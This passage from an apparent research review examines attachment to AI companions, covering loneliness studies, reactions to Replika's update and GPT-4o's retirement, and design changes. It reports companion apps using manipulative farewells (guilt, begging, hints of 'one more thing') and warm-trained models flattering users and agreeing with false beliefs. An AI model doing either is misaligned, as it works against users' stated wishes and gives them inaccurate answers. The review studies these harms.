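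This may be because emotional isolation was measured with a single question, while social connection was a broader measure that changes more slowly. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says she wouldn't expect a chatbot to reshape someone's whole self-image, and that subtler changes in feeling are more likely. The surveys were about four months apart, and the analysis was exploratory. Folk has also warned that other changes in people's lives could drive both.

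*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. Of 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second, and 108 of those had stopped using the app. People who had made the app a larger part of daily life at the start were more likely to keep using it, but using it mainly for companionship made no clear difference.

Users who were more engaged at follow-up spent less time with other people in person (β = −0.17 for intensity of use), and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbot use displacing human contact. But they measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so someone whose friends had moved away might equally have turned to Character.AI afterwards. The indirect association between use and well-being through human contact was also small, at −0.02.

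Other studies suggest the opposite. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which a Replika group and a comparison group started out equally lonely, but the Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, particularly if they had few human ties. Among the users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent were lonelier. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. We therefore can't predict whether a companion will help someone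 just from knowing that they have few friends. The Guangzhou result suggests that emotional dependence also matters.

### Age and early signs of problematic use

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 participants in the five-week study by Chandra and colleagues about problematic use, such as preoccupation with AI and interference with sleep or work, a year after the study ended. Nine personal characteristics, including loneliness, impulsivity and mental health, together explained only 14% of the variation in problematic use. Age was the only clear predictor, and older participants reported more problems.

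This result runs against the usual worry about teenagers, but it mostly compares people in their thirties with people in their fifties, since only three of the 114 participants were under 26 and four were over 65. Zhang and colleagues also found that older Character.AI users used the platform slightly more intensively and more for companionship (β = 0.11 and 0.12). In the same study, men later used it more for companionship than women, and non-binary users were less likely to continue using it.

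Suh and colleagues learned more from people's reasons for using AI. At the end of the original study, participants rated four motives: escape, company, entertainment and practical help. All four predicted more problematic use a year later, and their average correlated with it at 0.55. Even people with practical motives reported more problems, apparently because many of them also used AI to manage their feelings. This explanation is less certain because the researchers measured emotional use and problematic use at the same time, and the scale for problematic use itself covers turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness.

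People whom researchers had randomly assigned to hold daily emotional conversations with AI for five weeks reported no detectable increase in problematic use a year later compared with people who had used it as usual. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison could have missed an effect of up to about half a standard deviation. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale, so the study can't show what leads to severe cases.

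### Profiles of users

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) studied 467 adults in the US and UK who used AI socially, three-quarters of them through general-purpose assistants. They sorted these adults into groups with similar combinations of answers. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 7. Closeness is how much people felt the AI overlapped with their sense of self.

| Profile | Share | Closeness | Valued its usefulness | Credited it with feelings | Loneliness |
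|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.69 | 6.95 | 3.94 | 2.63 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.58 | 6.23 | 3.36 | 3.39 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.38 | 5.21 | 3.43 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.28 | 5.40 | 1.69 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.00 | 4.56 | 1.13 | 4.05 |

The people who felt closest to their AI also valued its usefulness most, so users don't divide neatly into those who value competence and those who feel close. The closest group was also, on average, undecided about whether the AI could feel anything. Someone can apparently have a strong bond with a chatbot without believing it has feelings, which suggests that reminding users it has none would do little to weaken such a bond. But the closest group scored highest, and the most distant group lowest, on every measure used to build the profiles, so some of the pattern may reflect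 how generously people rate things.

Users with similar levels of dependence can also have very different social lives. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) found seven profiles among 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Two of them, "fulfilled dependent" users (18%) and "lonely moderate" users (14%), had similarly high levels of problematic use. The fulfilled dependent users were less lonely than average and had adequate human contact, while the lonely moderate users were very lonely and had little contact. Across the whole sample, chat length did not predict loneliness once the researchers controlled for personality and social ties.

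A company shouldn't use these profiles to label individual customers. The groups in the seven-profile study scored −0.04 on a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, so many people fitted a neighbouring group about as well as their own. Sahandi and Banks describe their five profiles as points along a continuum.

### How much the person explains

The UK trial allows a rough comparison between the design and everything else. In its goodbye test, separation distress was 29.7 points higher among the 44% who chose to say goodbye than among the rest, about five times the difference between warm and cold models. That gap alone implies a variance of at least:

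0.44 × 0.56 × 29.7² ≈ 217

If half the participants had a warm model and half a cold one, a six-point difference between the groups would contribute a variance of (6.04/2)², or about 9. The model's manner therefore accounts for at most about 4% of the variation in separation distress. The rest includes lasting differences between people, but also the topic they were assigned, their mood that day and the imprecision of a single question. A more drastic change, such as a model that can't hold a conversation, would account for more of the variation.

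Some direct evidence suggests that part of the bond comes from the user. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, the 110 users at first saw the researchers' generic chatbot differently from their own companion, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week. The study didn't include people without a companion, so we can't tell whether the convergence came from personality or from habits learned with their own companion.

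Design still matters because developers can change it, but they can't choose how much their customers want company. A small average shift across millions of users could also include large changes for some of them. Averages are most likely to hide changes in people who strongly want connection, people who are anxious about being abandoned, and the small share who already have a close bond. A company that looks only for loneliness can also miss dependent users with full social lives.

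These studies don't establish whether human-like cues affect such people more than others. Detecting such a difference would take far more people than the 78 in the Replika trial's chatbot group. A company could test for it by measuring users' wish for connection, then randomly assigning them a warmer or plainer version and comparing the effect among high and low scorers. It would have to recruit its own regular users as well as newcomers, since most people who are simply given a companion stop using it within weeks.

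## What people miss when a system is changed or withdrawn

Researchers struggle to recruit people who already have a close bond with a chatbot, but they can learn about these bonds from how users react when companies change or shut down a product, as they regularly do. If users mourn a companion that still answers at any hour, works as well as before and remembers their conversations, they must be missing something else. The table shows roughly what users lost and kept in the main cases.

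| Event | Access | Ability | Character | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic roleplay, February 2023 | Kept | Mostly kept | Changed | Kept |
| ChatGPT replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5, August 2025 | Kept | Changed, mostly for the better | Changed | Kept |
| The companion app Soulmate closes | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost, unless users saved records |
| The makers of the robots Jibo and Moxie end their online services | Lost, except for the robot's body | Mostly lost | Lost | Lost |
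| The Chinese apps Doubao and Qwen drop companions, July 2026 | Lost | Depends on the new service | Often felt different when rebuilt | Sometimes kept |

No company in these cases made a companion less capable while leaving its character unchanged, so we can't tell how much users would have minded that. People may also miss something different from what first attached them. For example, someone can become attached to a chatbot because it is useful and later miss its jokes.

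### Replika's 2023 change

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Users kept the companion and its history, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some called it "lobotomized". Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

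In *Mourning the Loss of AI Companions*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026, De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after this update with posts around ChatGPT's move to GPT-5, 54,861 posts in all. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also used terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope", though using these words does not amount to a diagnosis.

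De Freitas adds that users who described either chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health and to want the old version back. That fits attachment theory, but people who write about a chatbot as a lost partner tend to use the language of grief anyway.

An earlier working paper, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), analysed 12,793 Replika posts and found a smaller rise in negative ones, from about 25% to 38%. The share did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after Replika added a new feature in June 2023, so users weren't simply objecting to any update. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad. Of these, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described its total loss.

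Some of the anger was ordinary customer dissatisfaction. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, while those mentioning mental health rose from 4 to 63. Erotic roleplay was both part of the companion's character and a service people had paid for, so this case can't fully separate the loss of a personality from the loss of a function.

### Expected mourning

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such reactions go beyond disappointment by asking 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed: their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. On a 100-point scale, the users rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be, and then how much they would mourn the loss and find life less meaningful.

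In the working paper, expected mourning averaged 74.8 for a pet, 64.0 for Replika and 46.6 for a favourite brand. Replika also scored above a favourite app, a game character, a voice assistant and a car. But people expected losing the app to disappoint them about as much as losing Replika (75.4 and 74.9). Replika scored higher than a voice assistant or a brand on both measures, but it differed from most other technologies more clearly in mourning than in disappointment.

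The ranking comes from people who were already devoted to Replika. The company's chief executive helped recruit them through its official online communities, and about half saw their companion as a partner. Keen players of romance games might well rank a game character higher. The participants were also predicting how a loss would affect them, and people can be wrong about that.

Weekly hours of use accounted for about 17% of the variation in how much people expected to mourn each thing, compared with 6% for the type of thing. As in other studies of time spent, people may have used a thing more because they were already fond of it.

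### Imagined updates

The same working paper includes two experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update to their own companion. Each person read about one randomly chosen update.

| Experiment | Imagined update | Expected mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| First (320 people) | No change | 8.5 |
| | The companion turns cold and rejects the user | 50.6 |
| | The same, but users can switch back | 39.0 |
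| Second (302 people) | No change | 13.9 |
| | It understands language and feelings much better | 21.4 |
| | It can talk to thousands of users at once and love hundreds of them | 40.0 |

An update that made the companion cold but otherwise left it the same raised expected mourning by 42 points. One that improved its understanding raised expected mourning by 7.5 points. Participants agreed that this version was more capable, but thought it was less like the original companion (45.7 on a scale of changed identity, compared with 18.4 for no change). They reacted even more negatively to an update that made the companion love hundreds of others, though they also rated it as a technical improvement.

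These results suggest that people mind losing a companion's affection, or its exclusive affection, far more than they mind a change in its skills. But both unwelcome updates amount to rejection, which is an extreme change of character. A companion that only became more formal might cause much less distress. The experiments also didn't test a companion that stayed loving but began to lose track of conversations, so they can't establish whether character matters more to people than ability.

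In another study in the working paper, people thought that a companion's identity changed more when it became cold or lost erotic roleplay than when it lost its facial expressions. In an existing bond, how a companion treats its user may therefore matter more than its facial cues.

### The end of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, users kept the same service, but most could no longer choose the old model. After protests under the hashtag #Keep4o, the company restored it within days for paying subscribers.

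*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces what happened next. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, it announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. Posting under the hashtag was highest around that date, exceeding its August peak.

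Two studies looked at why people wanted GPT-4o back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% expressed practical dependence, for instance because someone had built their work around the model, and 27% expressed relational attachment. These figures include the 6.3% that expressed both. Roughly two-thirds of the posts expressed neither.

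Nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment, but fewer than a quarter of the posts about attachment mentioned practical dependence. One person wrote of using GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, which could belong in either category. Another, who had named the chatbot Rui, did not see the replacement as the same companion, even in the same app and account: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

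Wu's study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to analyse gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could count towards two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of replies | 31% |
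| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11% |

Relationships and style again came ahead of practical help, but the categories overlap. "Quality of replies" could mean warmth or skill, and the last category combines practical support with shared memories. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, sorted the posts. Each account contributed almost ten posts on average, so a few hundred committed campaigners could have shaped the percentages.

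### Whether newer models had less empathy

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. In March 2026, Keeman and Keeman tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 to 10.

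| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models were better at detecting when someone was in danger, but somewhat more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, the crisis detection score of GPT-4o, the model people missed, fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

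The test is weak evidence against the protesters. It didn't include the full GPT-5, and OpenAI withdrew o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o. Scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for differences to appear. The researchers told every model to "be warm", which may have removed the difference that users noticed. One of the researchers also founded the company that sells the scoring tool, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human experts.

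Keeman and Keeman may not have tested the version of GPT-4o that people mourned. Their empathy study lists its model only as GPT-4o. According to Wu, developers could use ChatGPT's later version only under a temporary name, which OpenAI withdrew on 17 February 2026. The company kept no permanent copy of that version for developers.

Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, compared the chat versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 soon after GPT-5's release. It paid 490 people to discuss personal matters with both models without telling them which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of 850 conversations and GPT-5 in 43%. Chance could explain the five-point gap, which has a standard error of about 3.3 points, though the company calls it a clear preference. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes an informal online test in which a slight majority of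 the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5.

The raters noticed differences in manner. They marked GPT-4o as too flattering in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%. They found more than half of each model's replies robotic, though fewer of GPT-4o's. Some felt that GPT-4o understood their vulnerability, while others found its praise excessive and preferred GPT-5's practical suggestions.

People with no history with either model were thus almost evenly divided. The protesters may have had unusual tastes, or they may have grown attached to a manner that would not impress a new user. In either case, a short blind test can't measure what a long-term user loses.

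### Whether character mattered more than ability

The August 2025 launch of GPT-5 is a poor test of whether character matters more to users than ability. The users who protested were rejecting a more capable successor, but some may have done so because their own answers really had become worse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system for choosing between versions of GPT-5 had broken on launch day, which made it seem "way dumber". Even when that system worked, the quality of the answers varied. In another post, Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, as saying that people who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got one of the worst models available.

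This explanation was weaker by February 2026. OpenAI had moved to GPT-5.2 and said it had improved the newer models' personality and let users adjust their warmth (OpenAI, 2026). Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which suggests that the protesters were a small minority and that nearly everyone else accepted the successor or at least didn't bother to switch back.

The figure understates demand, however, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The protests show that some people cared a great deal about one model, but not what the typical user valued.

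Dislike of forced change explains part of the reaction. In Lai's data, 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. But they were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief, so the two complaints seem partly separate. The experiment with imagined updates also suggests this, because the company imposed the improvement in understanding too, yet that improvement raised expected mourning far less than coldness did.

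Lost workflows are harder to rule out as a reason people miss a model. OpenAI said that subscribers had asked for GPT-4o both for creative work and for its warmth. A writer who has spent months learning how to get good drafts from one model loses that skill when the model is withdrawn, even if its successor scores higher on every test.

The biggest difficulty is that "more capable" usually means better at the tasks developers measure, such as coding and mathematics. Users who want witty, attentive conversation may find the older model better at it, in which case choosing that model is partly a judgement about competence. Character and conversational ability overlap here, as human-like cues and feeling heard do in the experiments on warmth.

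The GPT-4o case therefore supports the narrower claim that, for some attached users, gains in general ability don't make up for the loss of a familiar manner. It doesn't show that they would accept a less able model. OpenAI could have tested ability and manner separately by randomly assigning some users to the new model trained to talk like GPT-4o, and others to the old model with GPT-5's more reserved style. If the second group had missed the original chatbot more, manner would be the likelier explanation.

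### Shutdowns

Users of the companion app Soulmate had some warning before it closed, but they lost their companions completely. Jaime Banks, a researcher who studied their reactions, told Scientific American that many were struggling and expressed deep grief, although they knew the companion wasn't a person. In Banks's summary, they felt that "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". Some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Others believed it existed only in that app and grieved as if it had died.

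When a home robot's service ends, its owners still have the body. Jibo danced, apologised and seemed nervous, but it depended on its maker's servers. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) reports that before the company turned them off, the robot told its owners, "I've really enjoyed our time together", performed one last dance and fell silent.

Moxie was a small blue robot that taught children social skills. When its maker, Embodied, shut down the service, parents posted videos of children sobbing and begging to save their friend. The company offered OpenMoxie, a way to keep the robot running, but families needed technical skill to use it. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Want You to Die*, used four of the videos in a survey asking 72 adults who was responsible for the children's distress. The researchers picked clips that showed distress, and the respondents were not Moxie's owners,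 so the study can't show how many children were upset or for how long.

The way a company stages the ending can add to the distress. One respondent objected that developers had programmed Moxie "to more or less simulate death". In *It was Tragic* (2025), after a single session, people associated even an industrial robot's shutdown movement with death. People also mourned NASA's Mars rover Opportunity on social media, as Yang and colleagues mention, though hardly any of them can have used it. Sadness at a farewell is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of a bond.

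China's recent shutdowns come closer to separating memory from character. New rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen removed its companions the same day. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move theirs to a sister app, Sixth Tone reports. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 89 posts about the changes on the social network RedNote, along with more than 3,400 comments and replies.

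Many users copied conversation histories, personality descriptions and voice recordings to other services, then checked whether the new companion could recall their shared past. This often failed to bring back the same companion. One user said theirs felt like someone different after the move. Another, who had talked to theirs for nearly three years, doubted that copied memories and character could make it the same one. These users wanted the companion to speak and relate to them in a familiar way, and to draw on their shared history in conversation.

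This suggests that memory alone can't preserve a bond, at least for the people who described failed moves. But the new services ran different models and memory systems, so a companion might have the full history and still use it badly. Everyone also knew they were talking to a copy, which could make small differences seem larger, much as an AI label makes the same words seem less caring.

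## Design changes and what they do

The Replika and GPT-4o cases show that changing a product can hurt people who are already attached to it. A developer who wants to reduce harmful attachment therefore has to ask whether a new design works and how it affects existing users. Researchers have answered these questions for very few changes. The table separates evidence about attachment from evidence about engagement or opinion, which are easier to measure.

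| Change | Evidence on attachment | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A plainer, less relationship-seeking style | One month-long randomised trial | Engagement, opinion and wellbeing |
| No claimed feelings or life story, with the rest unchanged | None | Opinions of people reading other people's chats |
| Referral to other people | None | How often models do it |
| Farewells without guilt or pleading | None | Engagement, and opinions of the company |
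| Break reminders, session caps and fewer unprompted messages | None | Only indirect |
| A ban on minors | None | Users' posts |
| Repeated reminders that the system is not human | None; a single AI label slightly lowered closeness | Opinions of people reading other people's chats |
| Switching memory off | Two randomised trials, with little effect | Personalisation and disclosure |
| Notice before retirement, and designed endings | None | Users' posts |

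### Less claimed emotion, less warmth

A developer can stop a model from claiming to have feelings, a childhood or a sister while keeping its humour and sympathy. The model should then seem less like a person with their own life, whom the user could miss or let down. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, a colder style reduced separation distress, but that style changed several cues at once, so removing only these claims would probably have a smaller effect.

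Attachment in that trial peaked at moderate warmth, so a company that tones down a very warm companion could make users more attached to it. To weaken the attachment, the company would have to reduce warmth well below that level, and users would probably lose some comfort as a result.

Users can often undo a change made through written instructions by asking for more warmth. They may also feel rejected if a companion's style suddenly becomes plain, so it would be safer to try a new style on new customers first.

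### Whether warmth makes models less accurate

A plainer style may have a benefit unrelated to attachment. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

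The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on every test. The increase in error rate ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine and averaged 7.4, but the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. When the user expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Warm models were also more likely to go along with a user's mistaken belief. This is a serious problem for companion chatbots, since people often confide in them when they are sad and hoping for agreement.

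Retraining can damage a model regardless of the style taught, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than retraining it to be warm.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that warmth is the root cause of these declines. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained three small models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, with either the original replies or warm rewrites of them. Training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones, though results varied by model. DeepSeek-R1's trivia score fell by 14 points with the original replies and 5 with the warm ones, while Llama's fell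 by 2 and 6.

Both studies could be right. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison only on larger models, and the smallest of their five models was the only one to lose general knowledge after warmth training. Small models may lose knowledge after any retraining on casual chat, while in larger models the warm style itself may cause more of the damage.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues, using 4,803 examples closer to the tests, also suggests that warmth matters. One set of replies was warm throughout, while the other matched its tone to the subject: direct for mathematics, firm where users might want flattery, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On a test of honesty under pressure, uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points, and the mixed tone did better than uniform warmth in every case. Flattery persisted with both sets, however.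 On questions designed to elicit agreement with the user, the best of these models avoided agreeing less than 10% of the time.

Matching a chatbot's tone to the subject is a promising way to protect accuracy, but it may do little to reduce attachment, because the chatbot would still be warm when people confide in it.

Warmth and agreement can be separated, at least in written replies. *FIGS* (2026) includes 50 pairs of replies with the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning. One reply in each pair then reaches the conclusion that the facts support, and the other simply agrees with the user. In one case, a parent asks whether it was wrong to stop grandparents who had refused flu shots from holding a newborn. Developers can use such pairs to check that a test for flattery doesn't also penalise kindness.

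### Referral to other people, and the INTIMA test

A model can encourage users to talk to friends, family or a therapist about their problems. This is meant to keep the chatbot from becoming their only source of comfort, so it targets users' dependence on the chatbot more than their fondness for it.

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a test that covers referral among other behaviours. They started with 53 Reddit posts about bonds with AI and listed what the users did, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 messages from imaginary users who behave in these ways. The model under test answers each message once. Another model, Qwen-3, rates how strongly each answer shows ten traits: four that reinforce companionship, four that set boundaries and two that are neutral.

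| Kind of reply | Traits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforces companionship | Excessive agreement, human-like claims, presenting itself as better than people, prolonging the chat | Google's Gemma-3 welcomes a name from the user: "It makes our conversations feel more personal" |
| Sets a boundary | Referral to people, admitting it can't replace a professional, explaining that it is a program, declining a human role | Microsoft's Phi-4 answers a declaration of love: "I'm not a person and don't have feelings or consciousness" |
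| Neutral | Answering the request without affecting the relationship, or missing the point | A plain recipe for a user who asked for one (an invented example) |

One answer can do several of these things. For example, when a user said that nobody else truly understood them, OpenAI's o3-mini replied that it was "always ready to listen", but also that the user deserved support from the people around them.

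All four models in the study reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 reinforced it the most and Phi-4 the least. The models' behaviour also depended on the subject. Claude-4 Sonnet was the most likely to recommend human relationships to users who expressed love or friendship, but it set few boundaries with users who mentioned loneliness, grief or a need for therapy. o3-mini set more boundaries with those users.

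A developer can use INTIMA to check whether an update has made a model clingier, but not whether users become less attached, because its users are imaginary and each exchange ends after one reply. The scores also need careful interpretation, because an offer to keep talking can count as an attempt to retain the user even when the user needs to talk.

Referring people to other help can also keep a model from answering their questions. When Shi and colleagues added emotional statements to medical questions, the original Llama model sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering, and its accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. Advice to talk to a friend may also sound dismissive to someone who has no friends to call. A better reply would answer the question first and then suggest something the person can do.

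### What bystanders think of companion-like replies

Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), in *COMPANIONSIM*, asked people to judge companion-like behaviour from the outside. They had a language model write both sides of 2,240 short conversations, most of them built around one behaviour:

- Thirteen behaviours were companion-like, such as claiming a relationship with the user ("Well, my darling") or with others ("My sister and I were talking the other day").
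- Two did the opposite. In one, the chatbot stated its nature ("I am an AI"), and in the other it belittled the user.
- A control had no special behaviour. An example is the answer "The oldest city in Spain is Cádiz."

Anthis and colleagues surveyed 628 people in the United States, then 3,646 in four countries. Respondents read chatbot text and rated how likeable and human-like the chatbot seemed, and how far they would trust it with their feelings and with tasks. In both studies, companion-like chatbots scored slightly lower for likeability and for trust with tasks. Terms of endearment and other claims of a relationship with the user lowered all four ratings.

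A general-purpose assistant could therefore probably drop endearments like "darling" and mentions of an imaginary sister without upsetting most people. The result is weaker evidence about companion apps, because CompanionSim's readers were judging someone else's conversation and had no chance to become attached. An endearment is also jarring in the middle of a factual answer. People in the UK trial, who talked to the models themselves, liked the warm ones more.

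### Farewells that discourage leaving

Some companion apps plead with users who try to say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited how often this happens by holding short chats with each app, sending a farewell and classifying the reply. Manipulative replies included appeals to guilt, hints of something worth staying for, and role-play in which the companion holds the user back.

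| App | Manipulative replies, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) |
| Talkie | 114 (57%) |
| Replika | 62 (31%) |
| Character.AI | 53 (26.5%) |
| Chai | 27 (13.5%) |
| Flourish | 0 |

The audit covered six apps, and one of them, Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, never used these tactics. The headline figure of 37% leaves Flourish out. Across all six apps, the share was 31% (374 of 1,200). A later paper by De Freitas also leaves Flourish out and describes the audit as covering five platforms, all of which used these tactics.

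GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each chat and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, although the abstract describes them as real farewells. On Character.AI, users also create the characters. The audit therefore shows what a user is likely to encounter, but it can't show that the companies intended it.

To measure the effect on engagement, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person received one of six replies, chosen at random, and could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and a reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines results from both experiments.

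| Companion's reply | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too early | 43 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

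All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye. The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, measured by the number of messages. Time increased at most about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half. In a sample of conversations where people kept writing, 75% said again that they wanted to leave. When the chatbot hints that it has one more thing to say, the user also practically has to ask what it is.

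None of this shows stronger attachment, since a person can stay for a minute out of curiosity or irritation and never think about the companion again. There is still a case for removing these replies, because they work against what the user has just said they want, and users would lose almost nothing without them. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made people more curious than an ordinary goodbye did, but it didn't increase how much they expected to enjoy continuing.

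Companies may not remove all of these replies voluntarily. Begging and grabbing made people want to quit, which gives companies a reason to stop using them. But the hint held people longest and didn't put them off, so a developer who deleted only the offensive replies would keep the most effective one. Better farewells also can't help people who close the app without saying goodbye. Only 12–23% of conversations in three other datasets included a goodbye, though the share was higher in long ones.

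### Why a companion's distress might hold people

De Freitas thinks that companions that plead with users to stay exploit the urge to give care. Attachment theory describes one system that leads people to seek comfort and another, the caregiving system, that leads them to comfort others who seem distressed. A companion that claims to suffer when its user leaves can engage both, so that leaving means giving up a source of comfort and also abandoning someone who seems to need help. He suspects that adolescents are especially vulnerable, as are older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after. He also suggests that caring for a companion may come at the expense of caring for other people.

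The farewell experiment gives this idea little support. Begging was the least effective of the five tactics, and curiosity and anger explained some of the extra engagement, but guilt explained none. Some replies did hint at care. When the companion begged people to stay, about half of those who kept writing did so politely, and one person reassured the chatbot and told it, "You take care of yourself too."

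Participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes, so this is a weak test of De Freitas's prediction that such appeals work better the more attached someone is. The researchers found no difference between 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, but they used the hint, which works through curiosity. A proper test would strengthen some participants' attachment over several weeks and then compare how everyone responds to a plea. It would need the same safeguards as a withdrawal test, since it could distress the participants whose attachment it strengthens.

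De Freitas recommends that developers keep companions always available, empathetic and validating, but remove appeals to guilt, simulated distress and any suggestion that the user can't leave. This would preserve most of what users value in them. Validation still needs limits because warm models readily agree with false beliefs.

### Break reminders, caps and the ban on minors

A break reminder suggests stopping after a long session, and a session cap ends the session. Both are meant to leave time for sleep, work and other people. No trial described here has tested whether either one affects attachment. The link between heavy use and dependence doesn't show that cutting people's hours would reduce dependence.

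People can easily dismiss a reminder to take a break, and one that interrupts a painful confession may feel callous. If someone follows the reminder and says goodbye, a companion that begs them to stay would defeat its purpose. A usage cap is harder to ignore but can cut a person off at the worst moment, and they can always open another app. A fixed closing time with an exception for emergencies would probably be less unsettling than a cap that takes effect without warning.

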